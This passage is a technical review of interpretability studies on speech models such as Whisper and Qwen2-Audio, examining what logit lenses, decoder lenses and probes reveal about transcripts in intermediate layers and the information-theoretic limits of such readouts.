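The output can get worse at a higher layer before it improves again. In one English clip, the speaker says "They worry me terribly" and then wishes to see some furniture without the dust on it. The decoder wrote almost nothing up to layer 20, and then a few unrelated sentences. From layers 26 and 27 it wrote "I'd like to see what this looks like", words that the speaker says in that order in the middle of the clip. From layer 28 it wrote a vague sentence beginning "They were", which contains less of the recording. From layer 30 it wrote "They worry me." dozens of times, and from layer 31 it wrote the whole passage, which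 differed from the final transcript only in the last name.

The looped phrase in this example correctly transcribes the first three words of the recording, but the decoder repeated them instead of moving on to the fourth. A monitoring tool that labelled the layer-30 output as a hallucination would miss that the words are in the audio and only the repetition is wrong.

### Traces of the recording in the invented text

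Glazer and colleagues remark that the invented sentences often begin like the recording. This also applies to the words from the middle layers of Whisper-medium that Langedijk and colleagues call irrelevant, though neither paper discusses them in this way. The speaker's first words are "turning off", and the outputs include "tornado", "turn it over" and "tony".

A Mandarin clip in the appendix of Glazer and colleagues begins with *zài jiā shàng*, "in addition". From layer 24, Whisper-large-v3 produced *zài Jiānádà*, "in Canada". From layers 27 to 29 it produced text about being "at home", *zài jiālǐ*, and at layer 29 the phrase repeated in a loop. All three phrases begin with the syllables *zài jiā*, though their characters and meanings differ. From layer 30 the decoder transcribed "in addition" correctly, then produced the numbers one to eight. The speaker soon mentions "first- and second-tier",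 which in Mandarin begins with the words for one and two.

Qwen2-Audio produced something similar with a Spanish clip that begins "Todo el día". From encoder layer 25 it wrote the name "tudor eliot", and from layer 27 a sentence about a film photographer called "todd elmore".

A likely explanation is that the decoder has no earlier words of the transcript to rely on when it chooses the first one, so the encoder states influence that word most. After "Yes, I need", a trip to the bathroom is plausible whatever the speaker said, and after "one two" most people would expect "three". Hughes's observation that the last encoder layers mainly help with late words fits this explanation. The furniture clip fits it less well, since layers 26 and 27 skipped the opening and produced words from the middle.

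This evidence comes from a handful of printed examples, and anyone looking for resemblances will find some by chance. A proper test would compare the opening sounds of each output with the opening of its own recording and with those of other recordings. If outputs matched their own recordings no better than they matched others, the apparent traces would be coincidence.

### "Kids are talking by the door"

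Qwen2-Audio's encoder started as a copy of the one in Whisper-large-v3, but its inner layers produce very different text from Whisper's. Glazer and colleagues report accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers. Below those, the output is hardly ever empty. One English sentence, "Kids are talking by the door", appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 clips, in all three languages.

"At least once" is a loose criterion when each clip has 33 readouts, counting layer 0. The sentence appears in 15 of the 33 for the Spanish clip, the only Qwen2-Audio example that Glazer and colleagues print in full. The model often presents the sentence as an answer, starting with "The person says". Other layers gave a Chinese phrase meaning "Aren't you bored being alone?", a question about barbecues and the opening of a video about programming a game. This example also shows that "the last five layers"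 is an overestimate. Layer 30 left out a phrase about bloodstained shrouds, layer 29 stopped after the first sentence, and layer 28 switched to English after two words.

The contrast with Whisper probably comes more from the decoders than from the encoders. Whisper's training format includes voice activity detection, as *Qwen-Audio* notes, so its decoder has learned to output no transcript for some inputs. Qwen2-Audio's language model learned to answer users' questions about audio, which seldom call for a blank answer. The encoders also differ, though, because Qwen2-Audio's developers trained its encoder further.

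Glazer and colleagues attribute the sentence to memorised training data. They suggest that it comes from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech and song, and that the model falls back on memorised sequences when it is uncertain. The sentence is certainly in the collection. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, had 24 actors perform the same two sentences in different emotions: "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". Each actor gave 104 performances. If the two sentences had equal shares, a model trained on the recordings with transcripts would have had about 1,250 examples of the kids sentence in its training data, amounting to less than two hours of audio.

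Whether Qwen2-Audio trained on them is unconfirmed. Chu and colleagues give the amounts of pre-training data in hours, which doesn't show whether they were included. *Qwen-Audio*, the paper on the predecessor model, lists emotion recognition among the training tasks, with under 1,000 hours of data. RAVDESS is therefore a plausible part of the training data, but emotion recognition only requires the model to output a label such as "sad". To learn the sentence as text, the model would also have needed transcripts or descriptions.

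If the model had memorised RAVDESS, the dataset's other sentence, which begins with "Dogs", should be about as familiar as the one about kids, but it isn't among the ten frequent phrases that Glazer and colleagues list. This is a further difficulty for their explanation but doesn't refute it. If the model gave "Kids" a probability of 30 percent as the first word and "Dogs" 29 percent, a decoder that always picks the most likely word would write the sentence about kids every time. A simple test would be to look up the probability of "Dogs" at that point. The claim that the model falls back on these sentences when it is uncertain also needs testing, because Glazer and colleagues did not measure uncertainty in this experiment.

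The counts have a problem. According to the list of frequent phrases, the kids sentence appeared for 263 Chinese clips, and a short, unclear Chinese phrase appeared for 89 English and 95 Spanish ones. That requires at least 447 clips, but there were only 400. Either some of the numbers are wrong or they count something other than clips. The version Glazer and colleagues published at AAAI 2026 still gives 390 out of 400. The main observation, that one English sentence keeps coming out for recordings in three languages, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

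If the counts are roughly right, the recording still influences which stock phrase appears. A Chinese sentence about not drinking alcohol came up 108 times for Chinese clips and 3 times for Spanish ones. Another, about looking for a female opponent, came up 81 times for English clips and once for Spanish. The cause may be the language or the recording conditions, because the clips for each language came from a different collection.

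### At what depth the transcript appears

The models have different numbers of layers, so it helps to express each layer as a share of the encoder's full depth.

| Experiment | Silence | Invented text or loops | Usable transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| jplhughes, 24 layers | Not reported | Below layer 9 (38%) | From layer 16 (67%) |
| Langedijk and colleagues, Whisper-medium, gadgets sentence | To layer 7 (29%) | Layers 8–14 (33–58%) | From layer 15 (63%) |
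| Glazer and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | Mostly, to layer 22 (69%) | Layers 20–30 (63–94%) | From layer 31 (97%) |
| Glazer and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio | Rare | To layer 27 (84%) | From layer 28 (88%) |

In the two 24-layer experiments, usable transcripts begin at about the same layer. Whisper-large-v3 goes through similar stages to Whisper-medium, but much later. At 63 percent of the depth, Whisper-medium transcribed the gadgets sentence with one mistake, while Whisper-large-v3 was still mostly silent.

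Model size is one possible reason, but the tests also differed in other ways. CoVoST 2 consists of single sentences, many of them short, while audiobook clips can run to several sentences and give the decoder more chances to get stuck. Decoding settings, such as a length limit or a safeguard against repetition, also change how often loops appear in the output. To separate these causes, someone would have to run both models on the same clips with the same settings.

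### Stopping early on purpose

A third Whisper experiment shows that having 32 encoder layers doesn't by itself explain why usable transcripts appear so late. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) got usable transcripts from layer 29 of Whisper-large-v2, which has 32 encoder layers, like large-v3. For some languages, these transcripts were better than those from the last layer.

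Shim and colleagues reasoned that slightly earlier layers might work better for a language absent from Whisper's training. The encoder's final layers represent meaning as well as sound, so what the model learned from other languages could cause recognition errors there. In these layers, a spoken sentence resembles its spoken translation in another language. To rule out names and loanwords as the cause, the researchers paired English, French and German recordings with Mandarin and Japanese ones and removed sentences that contained words with similar pronunciations. Software that compared the encoder states still found the right translation far more often than chance.

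They tried layers 24 to 32 on seven languages that they describe as unseen in training. For each language, they chose the best layer on one set of recordings, separately for character errors and word errors, and measured errors on another set. The chosen layer is in brackets.

| Language | Character errors, best layer | Character errors, layer 32 | Word errors, best layer | Word errors, layer 32 |
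|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 100.5% (24) | 138.2% | 106.6% (24) | 194.3% |
| Irish | 79.2% (31) | 85.5% | 101.3% (24) | 121.8% |
| Javanese | 36.1% (29) | 41.3% | 87.3% (29) | 90.8% |
| Cebuano | 17.6% (29) | 19.2% | 52.9% (29) | 54.4% |
| Kabuverdianu | 34.4% (29) | 35.1% | 91.6% (29) | 92.6% |
| Sorani Kurdish | 57.2% (32) | 57.2% | 102.6% (25) | 122.4% |
| Asturian | 16.4% (32) | 16.4% | 59.6% (29) | 58.7% |

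Five of the seven languages improved on both measures, but the largest gains don't necessarily mean that the model recognised more of the speech. Whisper tends to produce less text from earlier layers, which reduces the number of inserted words. Stopping at layer 24 lowered the word error rate for Kyrgyz from 194 to 107 percent, but an empty transcript would score 100. The same caution applies to the word error rates for Irish and Sorani Kurdish. For Sorani Kurdish, the last layer gave the best character error rate.

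The smaller gains for Javanese, Cebuano and Kabuverdianu are better evidence, because the transcripts contain much more of what the speakers said. For Javanese, the character error rate fell by about 5 percentage points. In an example from Shim and colleagues, the decoder wrote many Indonesian words when given the full encoder's output, but its spellings were closer to the Javanese pronunciation when given the output of layer 29. For Cebuano and Kabuverdianu, the error rate fell by less than 2 points, and Shim and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

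Layer 29 is also within the range where Glazer and colleagues found loops in large-v3. If most of the Cebuano recordings had looped at that layer, a character error rate of 17.6 percent would be practically impossible. Either the two versions of Whisper differ in their upper layers, or the loops depend heavily on the recordings and the decoding settings. In Javanese, at least, the last three layers of large-v2 moved some words towards a different language, in addition to putting a finished transcript into a format the decoder could read.

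## Transcripts that appear inside the language model's layers

The language model's middle layers often contain the spoken words at positions that hold only audio, in a form that the model's output matrix can turn into text. The clearest cases come from models not trained to transcribe. The intermediate layers of a speech encoder rarely yield a rough transcript.

### Speech, then text, then speech again

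The interleaved models that Sternberg and colleagues read come mainly from *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025), which reports that such models improve more efficiently with scale than models without text. Each starts as an ordinary text model, either Llama 3.2 or Qwen2.5, and gains a vocabulary of 500 speech units.

In an interleaved training example, about 30 percent of the words appear as speech units, in runs of around ten words. The model never receives a spoken word together with its spelling, but it often has to predict a written word after a spoken stretch. For example, the text "nine" may follow the units for "the ferry leaves at". A text model can already continue that phrase in writing, so training may favour converting the sound into something close to text and reusing this ability. This explanation is a guess, and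 Sternberg and colleagues don't identify the parts of the model that do the conversion.

They first measured how much probability the logit lens gives to text tokens and to speech units at the positions of each spoken word. In the 28-layer Llama-based model, speech units dominate in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and speech units again in layers 26 to 28, where the model prepares to output the next unit. When the input is written text, text tokens dominate throughout.

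This comparison favors text. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens, so a lens that spread its probability evenly would assign more than 99 percent of it to text. Sternberg and colleagues repeated the measurement with only the 200 highest-ranked tokens and found the same three stages. That restriction removes little of the advantage, because a random ranking would place fewer than one speech unit in the top 200 on average. The middle layers could look like text only because the output matrix doesn't decode them properly. Checking whether the text tokens match the speaker's words gives better evidence.

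### How many words each readout finds

Sternberg and colleagues ran this check on 282 short synthetic prompts with the last word missing, such as "The capital of France is", and on 2,100 natural recordings, 300 from each of seven collections. The table gives cumulative Recall@10 over all layers, with the rates for frequency-matched distractors in brackets.

| Readout and recordings | Llama, 1/3 interleaved | Llama, 2/3 interleaved | Qwen, 1/3 interleaved |
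|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, synthetic | 61.7% | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Latent lens, synthetic | 68.1% (14.8%) | 71.9% (16.0%) | 58.7% (15.7%) |
| Latent lens, natural | 40.3% (6.3%) | 51.7% (6.8%) | 43.6% (5.7%) |
| Linear probe, synthetic | 87.7% (9.3%) | 81.7% (13.1%) | 87.1% (3.5%) |
| Linear probe, natural | 89.4% (8.2%) | 87.7% (10.6%) | 88.0% (2.9%) |

The logit lens also found the spoken words far more often than the distractors and showed the same general pattern on natural speech, so word frequency alone can't explain the result.

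How well a model seems to transcribe depends heavily on the readout method. On the synthetic prompts, the first Llama-based model leads the Qwen-based one by 29 points with the logit lens. The gap is 9 points with the latent lens and less than 1 with the trained probe. Much of the apparent difference probably comes from how the two models store words, though a probe that finds nearly every word could also hide a real difference in how well they transcribe.

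The latent lens did much worse on natural speech than on synthetic prompts, while the probe, which was trained on labelled speech, did about equally well on both. For the first Llama-based model, the latent lens found 76 percent of the words in VCTK, a collection of read sentences, but only 25 percent in spoken Wikipedia articles. The latent lens scored highest on VCTK and Flickr8k, the only two of the seven collections that did not also supply training data for the models, so familiar recordings do not seem to have inflated the scores.

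Within a word, the text is readable at only a few positions. When a layer of the first Llama-based model has the right word in its top ten, it does so at no more than two of the word's positions in 82 percent of cases. The median number of positions is six. Recall is 9.2 percent at the first position of a word and 33.9 percent at the last, which makes sense if the model has to process most of a word before identifying it.

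Most words are also readable for only a few layers. Of the words that reach the top ten, 38 percent stay there for at least five layers in a row, and 17 percent for at least ten. The count starts at the first layer where the word appears, so an accidental early match can make a word seem readable for fewer layers than it is. Even so, few words remain readable for most of the text stage, which covers more than 20 layers.

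### "King" before "kingdom"

Some of the readable words are wrong. As a recording of "teacher" plays, the logit lens gives "tea", then "teach", then "teacher". "Kingdom" first appears as "king", "white" as "why" and "Pakistan" as "pack". Positions in these models cannot attend to later ones, so partway through "kingdom" the model has received little more than the sound of "king". "King" is a reasonable reading of the sound so far, but a researcher who looked only at that position would report a word the speaker never said.

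"Lime" is a better example of corruption. The lens first gave "lie" and then "line", a wrong word that sounds similar, and the model settled on it. The same states may still contain the right information, since "lime" could be a close second. The example also doesn't show that the language model made the mistake, because the quantiser may have turned the "m" into the same speech units as an "n" before the language model received them. Comparing the units for "lime" with those for "line" would test this. Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory and don't count how often such errors occur.

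Audio positions can also yield words the speaker has not said yet. For "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens returned "London", and after "United" it sometimes returned "States". In Maimon and colleagues' model with one-third interleaving, the missing answer was in the top five for 34 percent of prompts and in the top thirty for 57 percent. So a readable word may be a transcript of the sound or a prediction of what comes next. Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order in which the two appear.

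### What the training has to include

To find out where the text stage comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained seven versions of the Llama-based model with different starting weights and data. The table gives logit-lens recall on the synthetic prompts.

| Starting weights | Training data | Current word, top 5 | Current word, top 30 | Next word, top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained text model | 1/3 interleaved | 42.8% | 61.6% | 33.6% |
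| Pretrained text model | 2/3 interleaved | 43.8% | 65.0% | 32.3% |
| Pretrained text model | 5/6 interleaved | 1.1% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 2.3% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech only | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 1.7% | 25.3% | 17.5% |
| Random | 1/3 interleaved | 0.9% | 15.6% | 21.4% |

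Only the models with both a pretrained start and a moderate share of interleaved data put many spoken words in the top five. Other models' top-thirty scores of 15 to 25 percent are weak evidence of transcription. In the randomly initialised model with interleaved data, the next word appeared in the top thirty more often than the word being spoken, which could happen if the lens simply favours common tokens. Sternberg and colleagues report these scores without distractor rates for each version.

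The comparison shows that interleaved data can't quickly replace text pretraining, but it leaves open whether a model could ever develop a text stage without that pretraining. Training used about 1.3 billion tokens (20,000 steps of 32 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long), which is very little for learning a language from random weights. The randomly initialised models may therefore have failed because they were poor language models in general.

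The collapse at five-sixths interleaving is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving leaves the model too little pure text and pure speech. Pure text makes up a third of the tokens in the first version, a sixth in the second and a twelfth in the third. The first halving did no harm, but the second removed almost the whole effect. Only one model was trained per setting, so a failed training run could also explain the collapse. Scores vary considerably even between models with the same recipe. In the top-five test, the original model from Maimon and colleagues scored 55.2 percent, and the version that Sternberg and colleagues trained scored 42.8 percent.

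### Readable words and known facts

Models with more readable words also tend to score higher on a test of factual knowledge. A model passes an item if it gives a true spoken sentence, such as "The color of a banana is yellow", a higher probability than the same sentence with a wrong answer. Across models, the rank correlation between accuracy on this test and Recall@10 is 0.70 for the current word (p = 0.0053) and 0.65 for the next word (p = 0.0119). These p-values correspond to 14 models.

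Sternberg and colleagues treat the link between internal transcription and factual accuracy as only an association. They didn't change how much a model transcribes internally and then measure the effect on accuracy, and they note that randomly initialised models have some readable words but know few facts. Text pretraining is an obvious common cause, because it gives a model facts and, in these experiments, is also necessary for readable words. A group that mixes pretrained and randomly initialised models would therefore show a correlation even if transcription did nothing for factual recall. A fairer test would compare pretrained models that differ only in how well the lens can read them.

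*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) takes a causal method that researchers had used to trace factual recall in text models and applies it to SpiritLM, another model with discrete speech tokens. The initial results point to differences between speech and text, so even when a transcript is readable, the model may retrieve a fact about a spoken name differently from a fact about a written one.

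### Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa looked for internal transcripts in two connector models, whose language models output only text. The table gives the logit lens's bag-of-tokens precision and the CTC character probe's scores. Its layers are from the language model in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and from the encoder in Whisper.

| Layer | Lens, Ultravox | Lens, Qwen2-Audio | Probe, Ultravox | Probe, Qwen2-Audio | Probe, Whisper |
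|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The lens finds almost no transcript words in the lower half of either language model. Qwen2-Audio peaks at 0.226 at layer 28, with fragments in several languages, while Ultravox keeps rising. For a recording mentioning the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", layer 31 of Ultravox gave "the House of Commons in July". Unlike the interleaved models, these two don't produce speech units, which may be why their text fades less near the end.

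Billa interprets the stronger result for Ultravox as stronger internal transcription, but the two lens scores don't measure the same thing. The Qwen2-Audio score covers all tokens, not only those at audio positions, so words from a written instruction can raise or lower it regardless of the audio. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a study of Qwen3-Omni, avoids this problem by applying the lens only at audio positions.

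The upper layers pose another difficulty because a language model's states near the output mainly predict the next token. If Ultravox processes "House of" and predicts "Commons", the prediction counts as a transcript word because the speaker says it a moment later. The score can't distinguish this from transcription, whereas Sternberg and colleagues scored the current word and the next word separately. "July" also looks more like a plausible continuation than a mishearing of "April".

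From the start of Qwen2-Audio's language model to around layer 20, the character probe recovers about half of the characters. Its score then falls while the lens score rises. In Ultravox, both scores rise. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder outputs something close to a transcript, while Ultravox's language model builds the text itself. Billa attributes this to cross-attention, but Qwen2-Audio's language model has none, so the cause must be something else.

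The probe may be less suited to Ultravox. CTC can output at most one character per position, and English speech runs at roughly 15 characters per second. Qwen2-Audio has enough positions, at 25 per second. A connector that merged eight of Whisper's encoder vectors into each position would leave about 6 per second, so the probe could score no higher than about 0.4 even if every word were present. Researchers would need to check that each model has enough positions before comparing scores across models.

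The probe may also be weak, as its low scores for Whisper suggest. Billa interprets the dip in Whisper's middle layers as a stage of mainly acoustic processing before the later layers form text. This fits the decoder lens results, where transcripts appear late. But the probe scores as well at layer 0 as at layer 31, even though the decoder can transcribe from layer 31 but not from layer 0. Billa also ran interventions to test whether Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio depend on the readable text or merely contain it.

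### When the next word of a transcript settles

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the positions where Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio write their transcripts. They used 600 recordings, 100 in each of six languages. Their results show how a decoder chooses each token, not what the audio positions contain.

In both models, the token that the decoder eventually outputs has a low average probability until about layer 20 of 32. The probability then rises steeply and is high in the last three layers. The eventual token has a higher average probability in Qwen2-Audio, but it ranks first at an earlier layer in Whisper. This is possible because a token can rank first with a small probability if all the others have even smaller ones. In Whisper's middle layers, even the top-ranked token has a probability near zero, while in most layers of Qwen2-Audio the top-ranked token has a probability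 of about 0.2.

A confident reading can mislead. At layer 1 of Whisper, the lens gives its top token a probability of almost 1, although the token the decoder eventually writes still has a low probability. Whisper uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score its output, so the top token may be the one the decoder has just taken in. The tuned-lens research found a similar pattern in BLOOM, a text model.

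Glazer and colleagues also measured how closely the top five candidates resemble the eventual token in sound. The candidates sound much more like the eventual token from around layer 21 to 25 onwards, and Whisper's candidates sound closer to it than Qwen2-Audio's. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the eventual token joins the top five and matches itself perfectly. The rest suggests that in the upper layers the decoder is choosing among similar-sounding words, such as "rice" and "lice".

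From layer 21 onward, Qwen2-Audio's top ten tokens often also include the token after the current one. In Whisper, this starts only around layer 29, but its frequency then rises faster. A decoder with access to the whole recording can get the next word from the audio, so it isn't necessarily predicting that word from context.

Other models also show the late rise. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the final output token was among the lens's top three at each layer. In Kimi-Audio, the rate was zero before layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reached 40 percent in the middle layers and then climbed towards 100 percent from layer 21. These layer numbers aren't directly comparable with those for first place, because this test also counts tokens ranked second or third.

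### Reading a model while it listens

A *full-duplex* model, which can listen and speak at the same time, hasn't yet received the audio of later words. If the logit lens shows one of those words, the model must have predicted it. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to one such model, PersonaPlex. At each timestep of about 80 milliseconds, PersonaPlex takes in the user's audio and produces text and audio tokens for its own speech. While the user talks, its text output is mostly padding.

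The middle layers contain much more. When a user asked about renewable energy and said "their pros and cons", the lens gave "own" and "pro" after "their", "and" after "pros", and "con" and "cons" after "and". After "explain", it gave "why", "how" and "personal", none of which came next. In another question, it gave "water" around "tap" and "drink" around the "to" in "safe to drink".

These readings show that the model follows the conversation even when its output is silent, but they are more like continuations than transcripts. Almost any text model would complete the set phrase "pros and cons". Chang and colleagues print a few examples but don't report recall or distractor rates for them.

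They measured how well the states predict the user's next audio token across 100 conversations. Normally, the prediction becomes good almost as soon as the user starts to speak. If the user interrupts PersonaPlex while it is speaking, the prediction takes 7 to 8 timesteps, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover. The states also remain tuned to the model's own speech for around 20 timesteps.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the delay matters by interrupting PersonaPlex with 100 questions that begin with the key word, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" The model answered 49 percent correctly without an interruption and 28 percent with one. The share of answers that named the first word fell from 74 to 40 percent.

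Adding a vector to the states for three timesteps at the start of the interruption raised these figures to 45 and 72 percent. The vector is the average state during listening minus the average state during speaking. It contains nothing about submarines, so the information about the first word must still have been available to the model, at least in many cases. In a third model, Raon-SpeechChat, the same method raised correct answers to 17 percent, above the model's 10 percent without any interruption. That difference is small relative to the error margins, but the vector may also improve answers in ways unrelated to the delay.

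### Using hidden states to correct a transcript

Hidden states can help improve a transcript even if nobody turns them into words. In *Listen to the Latents*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them to find words that Phi-4-Multimodal is likely to get wrong. Phi-4-Multimodal's developers added speech to a text model, Phi-4-Mini, through small sets of extra weights, and removing those weights leaves the original text model.

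For each token of the transcript, Hsu and colleagues run both models. One receives the audio and the transcript so far, while the other receives only the text. At each layer they compare the two hidden states:

angle = cos(h_audio, h_text)

size = |h_audio| / |h_text|

Both values tend to be higher for names of people, places and organisations in some layers between 10 and 28. The difference comes mainly from the later tokens of multi-token words. These tokens are often predictable from the spelling so far, as "tras" is after "orches", which may be why the two models' states become more alike.

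When the values fall in the range typical of names, the method goes back to the start of the word, explores five alternatives and scores their tokens with both models:

score = 0.8 · log p_audio + 0.2 · log p_text

For the name "Karolyi", the alternatives included "Karoly" and "Caroli". The hidden states are used only to select which words get the wider search, and are not fed back into the model. The corrections come from that search and the text model's probabilities.

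The table compares this with other ways of correcting the output of beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate transcripts at once. The results are averages over eight speech datasets.

| Method | Word error rate | Error rate for words in names |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 6.36% | 18.29% |
| Text model rescores whole transcripts | 6.71% | 17.89% |
| Correction of every multi-token word | 6.41% | 17.91% |
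| Correction of words chosen by hidden states | 6.35% | 17.69% |

If the text model can influence the whole transcript, it helps with names but makes other words less accurate, because it has no access to the audio. Restricting it to words with several tokens avoids most of this harm without using hidden states. Choosing among those words by their hidden states lowers the error rate for names by a further 0.22 points and the overall rate by 0.06. Hsu and colleagues found similar differences between names and other words in the hidden states of a second model, Granite-4.0-1B-Speech, but tested the correction method only on Phi-4-Multimodal. They expect that other models would need new thresholds.

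## Does a failed readout mean the information is gone?

The decoder lens gets no usable transcript from the middle layers of a speech encoder, only silence, invented sentences and loops. The model may therefore seem to lose the speaker's words and later recover them, but this conclusion assumes that the lens would return the words if a layer contained them.

A readout can fail to find a word even when the layer still contains the information needed to transcribe it. If the model goes on to transcribe the recording correctly, the information was usually still there, because an encoder has no second copy of the sound from which to recover a lost word.

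### What a correct transcript proves

In an ordinary run of Whisper-large-v3, encoder layer 29 receives information about the recording only through the states of layer 28. Each later encoder layer uses the previous layer's output, and the decoder uses the final encoder output, its control tokens and the words it has already written. The weights are the same for every recording, so if the decoder always picks the most probable token, the states at layer 28 determine the whole transcript. Two recordings with identical states at every position of layer 28 would get identical transcripts, even if the speakers had said different things.

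The general rule is the *data processing inequality*. For any data X, any quantity Y that someone wants to know, and any computation t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. Processing can preserve or destroy information about Y, but it can't add any. If W stands for the spoken words and H₂₈ for the states at all positions of layer 28, then

I(W; transcript) ≤ I(W; H₃₂) ≤ I(W; H₂₈)

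Suppose a speaker names one of four equally likely departure times, which is 2 bits of information. If the model always gets the time right, the transcript contains both bits, and so must every encoder layer. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three times, the transcript contains about 1.37 bits. Every layer then contains at least 1.37 bits and at most 2.

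In the clip about dusty furniture, the decoder looped when given the layer-30 states, yet the full model transcribed the whole passage. Layers 31 and 32 had only those states to work with, so the states must have determined "furniture" and "dust". The same is true of the states at every earlier layer, however little of the passage the decoder transcribed from them. The same reasoning applies to a clip that loops at layer 28 and is transcribed correctly at layer 32, except that four layers remain to turn the states into something the decoder can transcribe.

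The remaining layers and the decoder can produce the transcript from layer 28's output, so the information is still there. The decoder lens skips those layers, so its failure shows only that the decoder can't recover the transcript from layer 28 directly.

### Where the proof stops

The inequality holds equally for layer 1 and for the recording itself, which clearly contains the words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this point about BERT, a text model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that no two word states are ever exactly equal, and they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Under these assumptions, the states in every layer of BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

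The guarantee also applies only to the states at all positions taken together. Attention may have moved the evidence for "dust" to positions far from the moment the speaker says it. A logit lens or probe that reads one position at a time can then miss the word even though the layer still contains the evidence for it.

In a language model, the guarantee for the audio positions is weaker still. The positions where Qwen2-Audio writes its answer attend to the audio positions at every layer, so they could copy a word at layer 20. The audio positions could then lose the word without affecting the transcript. A correct transcript shows only that the word is somewhere in layer 25, at the audio or text positions. Billa's character probe gets worse in the upper layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model. The inequality doesn't rule out that some of this decline is real loss at the audio positions.

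There is also no guarantee that the middle layers hold information the final output lacks. If the transcript has "five" where the speaker said "nine", the middle layers may or may not have kept "nine". The same is true of the speaker's tone of voice, which the transcript leaves out. The furniture clip ends with a name that the decoder wrote as "Sim" from layer 31 and as "Sin" from layer 32. The full model wrote "Sin", so the layer-31 states must determine "Sin", but they may not determine the name the speaker said.

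A correct word may also owe nothing to its own sound, as when noise drowns out "Commons" and the decoder guesses it from "House of". The states then do contain information about "Commons", but only because they contain "House of". The relevant quantity is how much the states H add to the surrounding words C:

I(W; H | C)

Predictable sentences can't show that this quantity is above zero, but sentences with unlikely words can. In the 700 synthetic sentences of the "white lice" kind, Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper wrote the likelier word 153 times and Qwen2-Audio 251 times. When Whisper wrote the unlikely word correctly, the context pointed to a different word, so evidence from the sound must have remained after all 32 encoder layers.

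*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* uses an audio-swap control to test whether a result comes from the audio or from a preference for one of the printed answers to a multiple-choice question. The paper reads only the audio positions, which come before the question and so can't attend to the printed options. This rules out the question as a source, though the model could still have guessed a word from other words in the recording.

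### How a word can become harder to read and then easier

If total information can only fall, something else must explain why transcripts become readable only in later layers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted coded messages. An encrypted message contains all of the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message makes the plans usable without adding information in the ordinary sense.

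Their measure depends on a set V of permitted readers. A reader f receives a state x and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any permitted reader can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

*Usable information* is the reduction in this penalty compared with a reader that gets no state at all and makes the same guess every time:

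I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no state) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V, the set of allowed readers, contains every possible reader. When V contains only linear readers, V-information measures roughly what a linear probe can extract, and later layers can increase it.

A hypothetical encoder has to distinguish "nine" from "five", spoken in a high or low voice, with all four combinations equally likely. Each of its states consists of two numbers.

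| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nine", high voice | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "nine", low voice | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| "five", high voice | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| "five", low voice | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Total information about the word | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable by a linear reader | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

At layers 5 and 25, the first number gives the word. By layer 15, the model has multiplied the first number by the second, so the word depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. No weighted sum captures this, so a linear reader gets the lowest average penalty by giving each word a probability of 50 percent every time, and its usable information is zero. A reader that can multiply the two numbers still gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)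 also describes highly nonlinear encodings that have high total information but low usable information.

The dip in Billa's character-probe scores in the middle of Whisper's encoder may be a case where the readout fails but the information is still there. The rise after layer 16 can't come from new information about the words. The middle layers may have stored the words in a form that a linear probe can't read, or attention may have spread the evidence over several positions, which the probe could miss because it reads each position separately.

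The dip could also come from the probe's training. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's states with simple word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's states can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than those vectors, because they also identify the word. But in Turkish, their estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to limited training data. Billa's probe was trained on 800 recordings, and differences of a tenth between layers could partly reflect how well each probe happened to learn.

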